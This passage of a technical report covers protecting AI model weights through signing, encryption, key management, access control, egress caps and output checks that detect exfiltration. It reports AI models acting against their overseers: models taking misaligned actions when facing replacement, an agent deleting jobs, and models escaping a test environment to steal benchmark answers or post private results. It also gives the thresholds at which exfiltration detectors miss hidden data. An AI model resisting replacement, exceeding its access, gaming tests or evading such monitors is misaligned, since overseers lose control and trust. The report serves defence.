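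In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean, a contributor to the signing project, argues that the model's signature should not also cover the lineage records. New records, such as the results of a security scan, keep arriving after release, and each one would invalidate the original signature. It is better to sign each record separately and tie it to the model's root hash. The drawback is that someone can then delete a record without invalidating any signature. To detect the deletion, the recipient needs a program that enforces a rule such as "reject any model without a build record from this team".

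ralphbean's companion proposal, *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, follows a model from its producer through Hugging Face to a company that uses it. The company's security team verifies the incoming records and adds its own, and a quality team adds test results. The production system serves the model only if both teams' statements are present. Part of this was still a plan, since Hugging Face did not yet sign the files it received.

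C2PA takes its approach from photography, where a camera or editing program attaches a signed history to a picture. C2PA calls this history a manifest, though it holds far more than a list of files. In its guidance, a fine-tuned model and an adapter each have two "ingredients", the base model and the fine-tuning dataset.

The history can be stored in a separate file or inside the model file. Embedding it in the model file is convenient, but it changes the file's digest. This happens even with WritersLogic's *c2pa-ml 0.2.0*, a third-party library that writes the history into the file's header without changing the weights. A developer therefore has to embed the history before signing with OMS, because embedding it afterwards breaks the signature.

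The status of this method is unsettled. WritersLogic says that the C2PA specification has a clause for two model formats, SafeTensors and ONNX, but none for GGUF, which is popular for running compressed models. According to the previous release, *c2pa-ml 0.1.0*, the specification defined no method for model files. Version 2.3 of the specification, dated December 2025, lists image, video, audio, font and PDF formats as embeddable, but no model formats. The clause is therefore probably very new, and a developer would be unwise to rely on other people's software to support it.

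*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes the most complete design, though it is also the least established. The design is a chain of five signed records, covering the training data, the weights, compression, deployment and each answer the model gives. Each record contains the hash of the one before it. The training record holds the root of a Merkle tree over the list of training documents. In Sharif's example of 15 million documents, a developer could show that one document was on the list by revealing 24 digests, or 768 bytes. This would not show that the training run used the list.

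Sharif also wants the compression record to include how much each layer's weights changed, so that a verifier can reject a file with suspiciously large errors. This should catch tampering during compression. It is a weaker defence against another attack Sharif lists, in which the full-size model behaves well but turns malicious once compressed. If the attacker has prepared the full-size weights so that ordinary rounding triggers the change, the errors will look normal.

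| Format | Status | Adoption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OMS | Specification published in June 2025, software labelled alpha | NVIDIA's own models in NGC, IBM's Granite 4.0 |
| In-toto and SLSA | In-toto is established for ordinary software, and the SLSA tool for models is a separate project | OMS uses in-toto; the SLSA tool supports two platforms |
| C2PA | Guidance for models published, embedding in model files unsettled | A third-party library |
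| Sharif's draft | One person's submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), due to expire on 2 October 2026 | None named in the draft |

Anyone can submit an internet draft, and the IETF asks people to cite drafts only as work in progress. Some companies are also trying an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a model's datasets, earlier versions and evaluation results. IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI* reports that IBM has released this kind of data for Granite 4.0 as a first step and that the standards are still changing.

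### One model, fine-tuned and compressed

Suppose the developer fine-tunes the example model to answer customer-support questions, then compresses the result to four bits per parameter. The register now has three models. In practice, the developer would probably fine-tune the 2 TB version and compress that, which would add another entry. The root hashes here are invented and shortened.

| | Base model | Support model | Compact model |
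| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size of weights | 1 TB | 1 TB | About 0.5 TB |
| Digests of weight files | Original | All new | All new |
| Digest of configuration | Original | Usually unchanged | New, because the file states the compression method |
| Digest of tokenizer | Original | Usually unchanged | Usually unchanged |
| Root hash | 7c1e | b204 | e95a |
| Parent in the register | Last training checkpoint | 7c1e | b204 |
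| Record that makes the link | Training record | Fine-tuning record, with 7c1e and the dataset's digest as inputs | Compression record, with b204 and the digest of the compression tool as inputs |

Digests alone show almost nothing about whether one model was fine-tuned from another, even if the weights barely changed. The exception is when the developer fine-tunes only some layers. If the first 90% of the weights are frozen and the file layout stays the same, about 900,000 of the million one-megabyte blocks keep their digests. Anyone with both lists of block digests can then see the overlap, unless compression has changed those blocks too.

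Some breaks in the chain are much easier to notice than others. If the team deletes the support model along with its entry, the compact model's entry still lists b204 as its parent, but a search for b204 finds nothing. A program can run this search every night. The break is harder to notice if an engineer compresses the support model on a test machine and registers the result without a parent. The compact model then looks as if it was trained from scratch, its signature is valid, and no search fails. To catch this, the register has to reject any entry that has neither a parent nor a record of a full training run.

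A record that names the wrong parent is harder to find. The engineer might compress an older version of the support model but copy a different version's digest, b204, from the register into the record. Every signature would still verify, and no search would reveal the mistake. The compression program can prevent this by computing the parent's digest from the files it reads, so that nobody types it in.

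A break in the chain matters most when an earlier model turns out to have a problem. If the developer finds poisoned data in the base model's training set, it searches the register for every descendant of 7c1e. A compact model with no recorded parent won't appear in the results and will stay in service. It also won't inherit any conditions the developer attached to the base model.

Much of the chain still depends on trusting the signer. Anyone with the files and the public key can confirm that the files match the list and that the key's holder signed it, and anyone with the records can confirm that the parent listed in one record is the product listed in another. But the signer only asserts that the fine-tuning job used the stated dataset, or that the approver read the test results before approving, and checking such claims requires evidence from outside the record.

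The compression step is the easiest to check independently. Someone who has the support model can run the same tool with the same settings and, if the tool is deterministic, should get the digest e95a again. Repeating the fine-tuning would take far more computation and usually wouldn't reproduce the digest, because small differences in the order of GPU arithmetic change the final bits. If the model is secret, only people the developer trusts with the plaintext weights can run even the compression test. A partner that receives only the records can check the signatures and confirm that the hashes match, but has to take the rest on trust.

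## Encrypting stored weights and managing the keys

With a register, the developer knows which files to encrypt. It then has to decide how many keys to use, who holds them, and when to replace or destroy them. These decisions determine how much one dishonest employee or one hacked service can expose.

### Two keys, one inside the other

The usual arrangement is envelope encryption. A model key encrypts the weights, and an outer key, which never leaves an HSM, encrypts the model key. For the example model it works like this:

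1. The job that saves the weights gets a random 32-byte model key from the HSM.
2. It encrypts each one-megabyte block before writing it, so no plaintext reaches the disk. Each block needs a 16-byte check value and a 12-byte number that never repeats under the same key. For a million blocks, this adds 28 MB.
3. The HSM encrypts the model key under the outer key. The result, the wrapped key, is 40 bytes long under a common method.
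4. The job stores the wrapped key beside the encrypted weights and erases the model key from memory.
5. To load the model later, a server sends the wrapped key to the HSM, which returns the model key over an encrypted connection. The server then decrypts the blocks itself.

The check values should also cover each block's position. Otherwise an attacker could swap two blocks, and both would still pass.

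The weights never pass through the HSM because it would be far too slow. At an assumed 100 MB per second, it would take almost three hours to decrypt a terabyte of weights once, and more than 11 days to do so for 100 groups of GPUs.

The weakness of this arrangement is that the model key leaves the HSM, so a server that has loaded the model has had both the key and the weights in its memory. The HSM also stops people from copying the outer key, but an intruder with an account that may request unwrapping can still use the HSM to obtain the model key. Such accounts are easier to steal than an HSM. RAND cites a finding that 5.5 of every 1,000 code changes saved on GitHub contained an unprotected secret, such as a password or access key. The developer therefore has to restrict who and what may request a model key, ideally to machines that have passed attestation.

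RAND recommends developing HSM-like devices with an interface specialized for machine learning. Such a device would presumably hold both the weights and the key, and output only the model's answers. An ordinary HSM can't do this because it has neither the memory nor the computing power to run a large model.

### Replacing a key

If an HSM administrator leaves the company, the developer may want a new outer key. The HSM then unwraps the model key and wraps it again under the new outer key, which changes 40 bytes and leaves the encrypted weights untouched. Rewrapping 1,000 keys involves only 40 KB of data and takes moments.

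To replace the model key, a machine has to read the whole terabyte, decrypt it, encrypt it under the new key and write it back. At an assumed 1 GB per second, this takes about 17 minutes for one copy of the example model. Fifty training checkpoints of 12 TB each would take about a week. The plaintext passes through the machine's memory, so the machine needs as much protection as one that serves the model.

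The right response to a leak depends on what the attacker has.

| What the attacker has | Useful response | What may still be exposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Encrypted weights and their wrapped key | Replace the outer key and destroy the old one | Nothing, if no copy of the old outer key survives |
| The outer key | Replace it and every model key it wrapped | Any encrypted copy the attacker took along with its wrapped key |
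| The model key, but no weights | Replace the model key and delete every file encrypted under the old one | Any old file the developer misses |
| The model key and the encrypted weights | None | The whole model |

Many organizations replace outer keys on a schedule. This is easy, but it achieves little unless the developer also destroys the old outer key. The developer has to rewrap the keys in its backups first, because it will no longer be able to decrypt any backup whose keys are wrapped only with the old outer key.

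### One key or many

Suppose the developer stores the example model at five sites. If it encrypts every copy with one model key, it can send the same encrypted file to each site. But anyone who gets the key at one site can decrypt a file stolen from any other, and the developer can't make one site's copy unreadable without re-encrypting the other four.

If each copy of the weights has its own key, a thief needs a matching key and file, and the developer can destroy one copy without affecting the others. But with five copies, the developer has to track five different encrypted files and avoid losing any of five keys. Separate keys also don't limit the loss once a thief has a matching pair, because every copy contains the whole model. With medical records, by contrast, a separate key for each patient limits a leak to one patient.

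Using a single key for everything at a site makes the site simple to close, but anyone who obtains that key can read every model stored there. It is better to give each copy its own model key and each site its own outer key that wraps the model keys there. An attacker who compromises a server that loads one model gets only that copy's key. An attacker who compromises a site's key service can still unwrap every model key at that site, but none elsewhere.

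### Who controls the outer key

The developer can run its own HSM, use the cloud provider's key service, or require several parties to act together.

| Control of the outer key | What one compromised person or service could do |
| --- | --- |
| The developer's own HSM | An administrator who can authorize requests could unwrap every model key; the provider's storage staff could read nothing |
| The cloud provider's key service | An insider with access to both storage and the key service could decrypt the weights without the developer |
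| Both, with the model key wrapped twice | Neither could unwrap the key alone, but either could stop the model from loading |
| Several people with shares of the key | One person could learn nothing from a share; the machine that combines the shares could leak the key |

The provider's service is the easiest to run, and the developer can set rules for who may use the key. But the provider's software enforces those rules, and the provider also holds the encrypted weights. RAND lists vendors with access to sensitive data as a separate route of attack, because a thief can break into the vendor without touching the developer's network. It also notes that attackers have repeatedly stolen or abused Microsoft's code-signing keys. Those keys sign software rather than encrypt data, but the incidents show that even a large vendor can lose control of important keys.

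Wrapping the model key twice protects against a security failure at either company. For similar reasons, the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires network links to have two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers. However, double wrapping reduces reliability, because an outage at either key service prevents any new server from loading the model.

None of these choices protects the weights from a provider that can read the serving machine's memory.

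**Secret sharing** splits a key among several people. To let any two of three people recover the key, a program treats it as the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis. The program picks a random slope and gives each person a different point on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key, but one point alone doesn't help find the key, because lines through it can cross the axis at any height.

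If the key is 7 and the slope is 3, in arithmetic that wraps around to 0 after 10, the three points are (1, 10), (2, 2) and (3, 5). Between the first two points the height changes by −8, which is the same as +3 in this arithmetic. Subtracting 3 from the first point's height of 10 gives the height at 0, which is the key, 7. Real systems use numbers as large as the key, and a parabola instead of a line if three people must act.

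When the shares are combined, one machine briefly holds the whole key. The developer can avoid this by keeping the key in an HSM that acts only after several people have approved. No single person can then use the key, but a flaw in the HSM could expose it. Thiergart and colleagues require two people to authorize critical operations on the most sensitive models. This rule would naturally cover exporting or destroying keys as well as staff access.

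### Backups of weights and keys

If the only HSM with the outer key fails, the developer can no longer decrypt the weights. The developer therefore needs a backup of the key, usually in a second HSM at another location, but each backup is another copy that an attacker could steal.

A RAND table of controls for model weights recommends regular backups in secure locations and lists model theft among the threats that backups mitigate. This seems backwards, because a backup helps a developer recover from deletion or tampering but gives a thief another copy to steal. Encryption removes most of this problem if the backups of the weights and the key are kept in different places under different administrators, so that a person who controls only one of them can't read the model.

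Secret sharing helps protect the key itself. To use invented figures, suppose over the storage period each custodian has a 5% chance of losing what they hold and a separate 5% chance of having it stolen.

| Backup of the key | Chance of losing the key | Chance of its theft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One full copy | 5% | 5% |
| Five full copies | About 1 in 3 million | 23% |
| Five shares, any three sufficient | 0.12% | 0.12% |

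The figures assume that the five custodians fail independently. If they all work in one office or keep their shares in the same brand of password manager, the real risk is much higher.

RAND's 2024 security levels allow less recovery as they rise, from backup and recovery tools at SL1 to an "irrecoverable key policy" at SL5. The SL5 policy bars alternative means of access and systems for retrieving keys. Under a strict reading, it also rules out holding a spare key in escrow, so a developer at SL5 has to accept that it may lose a model through its own mistake.

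A developer should also test that its backups work, which it can do without decrypting a whole model. It restores the model key, decrypts a single one-megabyte block, and checks the result against the root hash in the register. This shows that the key works and the block is intact. The developer can verify the rest of the file using the digest of the encrypted copy.

### Destroying a model by destroying its key

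Deleting a file often leaves the data on the disk. NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) describes three remedies. Clearing overwrites the storage that a user can reach. Purging makes recovery infeasible even for an advanced laboratory, but may leave the device usable. Destroying a device, for example by melting it, makes recovery just as infeasible and also leaves the device unusable. Shooting a hole through a drive doesn't count as destroying it, because a laboratory may still recover data from the rest.

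Overwriting is unreliable on flash drives, which keep spare capacity that the user can't address. Chandramouli and Hibbard give the example of a drive with 1,024 GB of physical storage, of which the user can address 900 GB. Overwriting it could miss 124 GB, about an eighth the size of the example model.

Destroying the key avoids this difficulty. NIST calls the method **cryptographic erase** and counts it as a form of purging. It usually takes a fraction of a second, regardless of file size. For rented cloud storage it may be the only workable method, since the customer has no access to the physical disks and often can't know how many copies the provider's system made.

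Key destruction works only under certain conditions. According to the July 2025 public draft of the guidance, an organization should consider it when all of the data was encrypted before it reached the storage device and the organization can eliminate every copy of the key. If the key has backup or escrow copies, the organization needs to be highly confident in how and where it kept them. The draft also warns about encryption software that stores keys in ordinary files, and advises combining key destruction with another method unless the organization is sure it has protected the keys and destroyed every copy.

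With envelope encryption, the developer can retire a model by destroying either the outer key or the model key. Destroying the outer key makes every wrapped copy of the model key useless, including those in forgotten backups, but it also destroys any other model whose key was wrapped with the same outer key. Deleting only the retired model's wrapped keys keeps the other models safe, but a single missed backup of a wrapped key can bring the retired model back. A developer that expects to retire models one at a time should therefore give each model its own outer key at each site. Whichever key it destroys, the developer must also shut down every server still running the model, because those servers have the weights in memory and may still have the model key.

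NIST published the final guidance in September 2025. NIST (2025) says this version expands the types of key that organizations may use for cryptographic erase and clarifies when keys managed outside the storage device may be acceptable. The second change matters for weights because in envelope encryption the outer key is always stored off the disk.

Cryptographic erase does not remove plaintext copies. If a training job writes a checkpoint unencrypted and a later job encrypts it on the same drive, fragments of the plaintext may remain in areas the second job never overwrote. Chandramouli and Hibbard rule out cryptographic erase in this case, and also when nobody knows whether the device previously held unencrypted data. The developer has to purge such a drive by other means or destroy it. It cannot do either to an unrecorded copy on an engineer's laptop or a copy that a thief has already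 decrypted.

Key destruction is also hard to prove to anyone else. A developer can show a regulator the HSM's log of the deletion, but no log can prove that nobody exported the key earlier. The same problem arises when a partner promises to destroy its copy.

### Keeping retired models for decades

Some developers have good reasons not to destroy old models. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep the weights of all publicly released models, and of all models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic wants to be able to make old models available again, and notes that some users value a particular model and some researchers want to compare models. It also reports that in tests some of its models took misaligned actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. More speculatively,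 it says that models might have morally relevant preferences about being retired.

The promise doesn't seem to cover intermediate checkpoints that nobody deployed, so a developer that made the same promise could still destroy most of what it stores. Fifty training checkpoints take up 600 TB, while the finished example model takes up 1 or 2 TB.

A retired model may stay online. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying subscribers, and to developers on request, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The machines that serve it must still be able to read its weights, so the weights are no easier to protect than before. Anthropic has not promised to keep its other models available in the same way.

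In *On model weight preservation*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that preserving weights could be reckless. If a model turned out to be extremely dangerous, for example because it was good at building biological weapons, Anthropic would need to shut it down quickly. If the company kept the weights, an outsider could steal them or an AI could copy them out. He concludes that in such a case Anthropic should break its promise to preserve the weights.

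Encryption offers an option between keeping a dangerous model ready for use and destroying it. The developer could keep one encrypted copy offline, destroy every other copy, and split the key among custodians at several institutions, so that recovering the model would take weeks and many people would know about it. This would greatly reduce the risk of theft but not eliminate it. The remaining risk is probably small enough to accept for an ordinary retired chatbot, but it may still be too high for a model as dangerous as the one Häggström has in mind.

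Anthropic calls preservation a small, low-cost first step. Storage is cheap, but keeping the keys safe and usable for decades takes continuing work. HSMs wear out and vendors stop supporting them, so someone has to move the outer key or rewrap the model keys before the old devices fail. When a custodian leaves, the developer should issue a new set of shares and destroy the old set, because enough old shares together would still recover the key. The developer also has to keep the configuration file, the tokenizer and software that can run the model, because the decrypted weights are not much use without them.

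Encryption methods can weaken over long periods. Chandramouli and Hibbard point out that encrypted data is only as safe as the weaker of its key and its encryption method. The developer can re-encrypt its own archive with a better method, though it must rewrite all the data to do so. It can't re-encrypt a stolen copy, so a thief who took only encrypted weights can keep them and wait for the encryption to weaken. By then the model may be obsolete, but one that can help build a weapon would still be dangerous decades later.

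## Controlling staff access and outbound data

Encryption protects the weights from anyone without the key, but not from an engineer who can log in to a serving machine or a program that compresses the model, because both work with plaintext. A developer can limit this exposure in five steps, in this order: reduce the number of copies, give researchers a narrow interface to the weights, require two people to approve direct access, log every use, and cap the data that can leave. The early steps make the later ones workable by reducing the number of access requests. A reviewer can read three requests a week properly, but will probably approve three hundred unread.

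### Fewer copies and a narrow interface

The register shows where the copies of the weights are. The developer can check which jobs have read each copy lately, then delete or archive unused copies. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can centralize weights on secured servers, whereas the know-how behind a model is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. A single set of access rules can therefore cover all the weights, as long as nobody keeps a copy on a laptop or a forgotten test machine.

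Staff who don't need to read the files can send a request to a program that has access, and get back only the result.

| Task | What the person sends | What the person gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing answers | Prompts | Text |
| Fine-tuning | Training data and settings | The register entry for the new model |
| Compression | A choice of method | A register entry and quality scores |
| Studying the model's internals | A request for particular measurements | Summaries of the measurements |
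| Repairing a failed server | Commands | Possibly anything in its memory |

Only the repair clearly needs direct access. Of the other tasks, studying the model's internals is the hardest to do through an interface, because the raw measurements are huge. Suppose the example model has 100 layers, each producing 16,000 two-byte numbers per token. The full record would be 3.2 MB per token, compared with about four bytes for the token's text. The researcher therefore has to run the analysis where the model runs and export only the findings.

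An interface that accepts any analysis program a researcher writes will also accept one that copies the weights into its results. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues therefore bans interactive coding environments from weight enclaves, the isolated groups of machines that may read the weights. The draft also warns of composition attacks, in which someone combines several permitted operations to extract data that no single one would release. Current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent this. One remedy in the draft is to permit only larger operations that the developer has verified to be safe both alone and in combination. This needs no help from chip makers, but it may be more complicated to implement.

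### Two people for direct access

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how an employee gets access to the company's weights:

1. The employee authenticates with a physical security key.
2. The employee gives a reason for the request.
3. A second person authorizes the request when it is made.
4. The permission expires automatically after a limited period.

Suppose, for illustration, that 20 people can reach the weights and an attacker has a 2% chance of taking over any one person's account in a year. The attacker then has a 33% chance of getting in that year if one account is enough, and a 6% chance if two are needed. Reducing the group to five people lowers these chances to about 10% and 0.4%. In this example, shortening the access list helps about as much as requiring a second approver, and doing both helps far more.

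These figures assume that the approver refuses every bad request, but an approver who sees only a written reason can't tell a colleague from a thief using that colleague's account. A phone call helps, and so does a request that names one model, one machine and one task. The NIST control that the SL5 draft adopts suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder. It also says organizations should consider emergencies, when waiting for a second person could be dangerous. Thiergart and colleagues add that at least one of the two people must come from the most thoroughly vetted tier of staff.

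Anthropic's security standard excludes "sophisticated insiders", which it defines as people who have standing access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. This definition includes everyone who can use the approval system. The control should still stop an outsider who has stolen one employee's account, which is the benefit Anthropic claims for it. It would probably stop some dishonest employees too, but Anthropic doesn't promise that.

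An employee can also get around the approval system by changing the software that handles the weights. A serving machine loads the model without human approval, so a hidden line in its loading program could copy the weights without an access request. To guard against this, Anthropic requires extra reviews for some code changes, cryptographic signatures on all of them, and a designated team for each critical part of the code. It also uses its model Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. This saves time, but the SL5 draft warns that attackers may write code designed to fool a model that reviews it.

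### Logging every use

A useful log entry for weights records who or what read them, the program used, the model's root hash, the approver, and how many bytes went to each destination. The machine should send each entry to a separate system immediately, so that an intruder who takes over the machine can't delete the evidence.

Anthropic reported in 2025 that it collects security events centrally, automatically flags unusual activity, and sets decoys that no honest user has reason to touch. It said two-party approval and limits on outbound data make access to the weights easier to monitor, presumably because they leave fewer legitimate events to examine.

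These records had gaps, which became clear when an unmonitored AI agent deleted jobs. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated on 19 October 2026, sets a goal of moving toward "eyes on everything" by 1 January 2027. The company wants to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI".

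Even a perfect log helps only if someone acts on it before the copy is complete. The faster data can leave, the less time they have.

### Capping outbound traffic

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected network in a given time. It relies on the weights being large. The example model's weights take up one terabyte, or 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits, and dividing that by the connection speed gives the shortest time in which a thief could send them out.

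| Outbound limit | Full model, 1 TB | Compressed model, 0.5 TB |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 11 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9.3 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 46 days |

A developer should plan for theft of the compressed model, because a thief would accept it in place of the full one. The limit on outbound data also has to apply to the network as a whole. If each of the 100 GPU groups serving the example model could send 1 Mbit/s, together they could send the terabyte in 22 hours.

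The right limit on outbound data depends on how quickly the security team reacts. If the team needs three days to notice and stop a leak, and the developer wants to lose no more than a tenth of the compressed model in that time, the limit has to be about 1.5 Mbit/s.

Limits on outbound bandwidth do not stop the theft of small secrets. At 1 Mbit/s, a 32-byte model key can be sent out in under a millisecond, and a thief who already has an encrypted backup of the weights needs only that key to decrypt it. A research idea that fits in an email also gets through.

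Anthropic called its limits on outbound data "preliminary" in May 2025 and gave no figure. It said the limits should eventually be low enough to make it very difficult to steal the weights before somebody notices, even for an attacker who has compromised much else. Anthropic describes most of its other controls as established good practice and these limits as more specific to protecting weights. To set the limits, the company had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which also helped it detect and respond to other problems.

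It described the limits as a step towards networks with no outside connection, if those become necessary. In May 2026 it was sceptical that such networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its work, though these lacked equivalent physical security. It now plans to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future".

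### The limits around a weight enclave

The SL5 draft relies on the cap more heavily than Anthropic does. Anthropic wants to slow a thief down until somebody notices. Thiergart and colleagues want the cap to prevent the theft even if nobody ever notices, and they set these rules for weight enclaves:

- Hardware enforces the limit on outbound data, so that an intruder who controls the software can't raise it.
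- The developer sets the limit from the size of the model and the expected attacker, so that stealing the weights would take unacceptably long. The draft gives no figure.
- Enclaves at different sites have no direct network connection to each other.
- The developer tests whether data can get out, monitors how much leaves, and looks for data hidden in legitimate traffic.

If a developer wants stealing the example model to take at least two years, it must limit outbound data to about 127 kbit/s, enough for roughly 4,000 tokens of text a second. If one AI agent writes 50 tokens a second (an assumed figure), the enclave can send out the full output of only about 80 agents. A laboratory that wants thousands of agents to do its research would exceed this limit.

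The draft suggests ways to work within the limit on outbound data. The developer can move systems that need a lot of data into the enclave, where their traffic doesn't count toward the limit. It can send only the conclusion of each answer, without the model's reasoning, or combine many results into one. The strongest model can also send out a short plan for an experiment, which a weaker model outside can carry out. The weaker model will probably do some of this work worse, and the draft doesn't estimate how much worse.

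All this depends on the model being much larger than the output people need from it. The draft states this condition and says that a developer needs other controls where it isn't met.

### When the outbound data is the product

A 1 Mbit/s cap on outbound data is impractical for a popular public service. If the example model sends its customers one million tokens a second at four bytes each, it sends 4 MB a second, or 1 TB in about three days. A cap that allowed this traffic would also let a compromised server send out the 1 TB of weights in about three days. The 1 Mbit/s cap would stretch the theft to 93 days, but the developer would have to turn away 97% of its traffic.

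The developer therefore has to inspect the contents of the replies. Filters can catch crude attempts to smuggle data out, such as long strings of digits or text that no model would normally write, but not reliably data hidden in ordinary-looking text (steganography).

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose checking replies by running the model again. A language model chooses each token partly at random, but the random numbers come from a starting value called a seed. With the same prompt, weights and seed, an honest server should produce almost exactly the same reply every time. The check works as follows:

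1. The machine that passes replies to customers logs each prompt and reply, with the seed and the model version.
2. An isolated verification server picks logged replies at random and runs a trusted copy of the model on them with the same seeds.
3. It scores each token by how likely an honest server was to produce it.
4. The security team investigates any large discrepancies.

Checking a reply takes less compute than generating it, because the verification server already has the reply and can process all its tokens at once. For short texts, throughput is about three to five times higher. Checking 1% of replies might therefore add around 0.3% to the cost of running the service.

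Checking a small sample of replies can be enough to detect stolen data. If the example service sends replies of 500 tokens, it sends about 173 million a day. If 1% of them carry stolen data and the verification server checks one reply in a thousand, it will check about 1,700 of those carrying stolen data each day. The choice of replies has to be secret, or the thief could hide data only in replies that won't be checked.

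The same prompt and seed don't always give the same reply, since GPUs round numbers slightly differently from run to run. When two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one the model picks. The checker has to tolerate these differences, so a thief can try to hide stolen data in them.

Rinberg and colleagues calculate the most data a thief could hide in a reply. Where the checker would accept only one token, the thief can hide nothing. A choice between two acceptable tokens carries at most one bit, and a choice among four carries at most two. Adding these limits up gives the maximum for the whole reply, whatever hiding method the thief uses.

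The tests covered four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters and used 500 prompts from a public collection of chats. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the limit was below 0.5% of the information in the traffic. At that limit, stealing a 1 TB model through 1,000 GB of traffic a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one. If the same percentage held for the example service, the theft would take about 19 months instead of three days.

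False alarms are a serious problem. Rinberg and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 0.01% in the body of their paper but the equivalent of 1% in the abstract. Even the lower rate would produce 100 false flags a second in a service that sends a million tokens a second. A security team can't investigate that many tokens individually, so it has to combine evidence from many of them. The paper leaves the method to each developer.

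### Combining weak evidence

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) describes a detector that combines evidence from token mismatches between a model's reply and a rerun. On the four models tested, between 41% and 87% of honest replies contained at least one mismatched token, so a mismatch alone is weak evidence of exfiltration. The detector gives more weight to mismatches where one token was clearly the most likely in the rerun, because rounding is unlikely to explain those.

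The detector keeps a running score that starts at 1 and changes after every reply. In a simplified version, suppose 10% of honest replies contain a suspicious mismatch. The detector multiplies the score by 5.5 after a suspicious reply and by 0.5 after a normal one. For an honest server, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score does not tend to grow. If a thief makes suspicious replies more common, the average rises above 1 and the score tends to grow. Four suspicious replies in a row raise it from 1 to about 915.

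The alarm sounds when the score reaches 200. A score that starts at 1, never goes below zero and doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 200 (0.5%) chance of ever reaching 200, however long the detector runs. Adding 0.5% for errors in estimating the honest rate gives at most a 1% chance of any false alarm. This limit holds only while the prompts, the model and the serving software stay as they were during calibration. A commercial service changes all three often, so its developer would have to recalibrate often.

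Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the detector on 1,000 simulated sequences of 250 replies for each setting, and the detector never raised a false alarm. The simplest alternative is to raise an alarm at the first token that Rinberg and colleagues' method rates as dangerous. This raised false alarms on nearly every honest sequence.

The new detector raised an alarm in every sequence when the thief didn't know the seed, typically after 6 to 14 replies. A thief who knows the seed is much harder to catch, and the results depend on the model. The detector caught every such thief on Qwen3-32B at 0.026 bits per token, but none on Qwen3-30B-A3B, even at 0.030 bits per token.

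At the undetected rate of 0.030 bits per token, the example service would take more than eight years to leak its weights, even if the thief controlled every server. A 32-byte key could leak in only about 8,400 tokens. Output checking therefore looks promising against the theft of whole models but weak against the theft of keys, although nobody has published a test on a frontier-size model.

For the check to work, Rinberg and colleagues assume that the thief has no other channel out of the server, that nobody can alter the logs, and that the verification server is honest. The verification server also needs the plaintext weights, so the developer has to protect one more copy.

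Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of its earlier targets, describes a related plan to tie each output to a specific set of weights, so that attackers couldn't secretly modify a model. In October 2026 the company said that it had a prototype running on production traffic and that it had begun to sign all its internal token traffic, which revealed one rare and harmless fault. The stated purpose is to protect output integrity, and Anthropic hasn't claimed that the prototype limits theft. The company clearly knows that output checking can help limit theft, since an employee, Keri Warr, co-wrote both papers on it.

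### When the insider is a model

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed two incidents involving models it was using internally, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. In one, versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards and a more capable unreleased model escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face that contained the answers to their test. In the other, an unreleased model was told to keep its benchmark results private but hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub. OpenAI withdrew that model and later returned it to internal use with better safeguards.

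Transformer doesn't report that any weights left OpenAI. An egress limit wouldn't have stopped the benchmark results from leaving, because they contain so little data. A limit enforced by hardware would still slow down a model that tried to copy its own weights out, even if it had got past every software barrier.

Thiergart and colleagues count such a model as a distinct kind of insider. Their draft defers controls specific to this threat to later versions, but they argue that defences against hostile states already address much of the threat.

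The overlap is real for egress limits and for the rule that only signed code may run near the weights, but it is much weaker for controls on staff. Background checks don't work on a model, and a model can't be kept away from its own weights while it is running. Models also write much of the software that enforces the controls. Transformer cites Anthropic's statement that Claude writes over 80% of the company's internal code. If Claude also helps review code changes, a fault in the model could affect both the change and the review. A sensible minimum is that people review every change to the systems that hold the weights, and that no AI agent counts as one of the two approvers.

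Outsiders can check very little of this. OpenAI disclosed the GitHub incident at least ten weeks after it happened. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to report regularly to a state office on the risks of using their models internally, but the public doesn't see the reports.

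## Attesting the machine that will run the model

A developer can decide which of its staff and programs may request a model key, but the server making the request may be in a building the developer has never visited. The server's administrator can make it report any name, address or software version. Attestation lets the developer rely instead on a report that the processor signs with a key the administrator can't access.

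### From power-on to verdict

Suppose a partner switches on a server that is supposed to run the example model. Nine steps lead to the developer's decision:

1. Long before, in the factory, the chip maker burned a unique secret key into the chip and issued a certificate for the matching public key.
2. At power-on, code that nobody can change starts first. It checks the maker's signature on the first piece of firmware, which then checks the next piece.
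3. As each piece of firmware and software loads, the machine records its measurement.
4. A program called the verifier sends the server a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
5. The chip signs a report containing the measurements and the nonce.
6. The verifier checks the signature, then follows a chain of certificates from the signing key to the chip maker's root certificate.
7. It asks the chip maker whether it has revoked any of these certificates.
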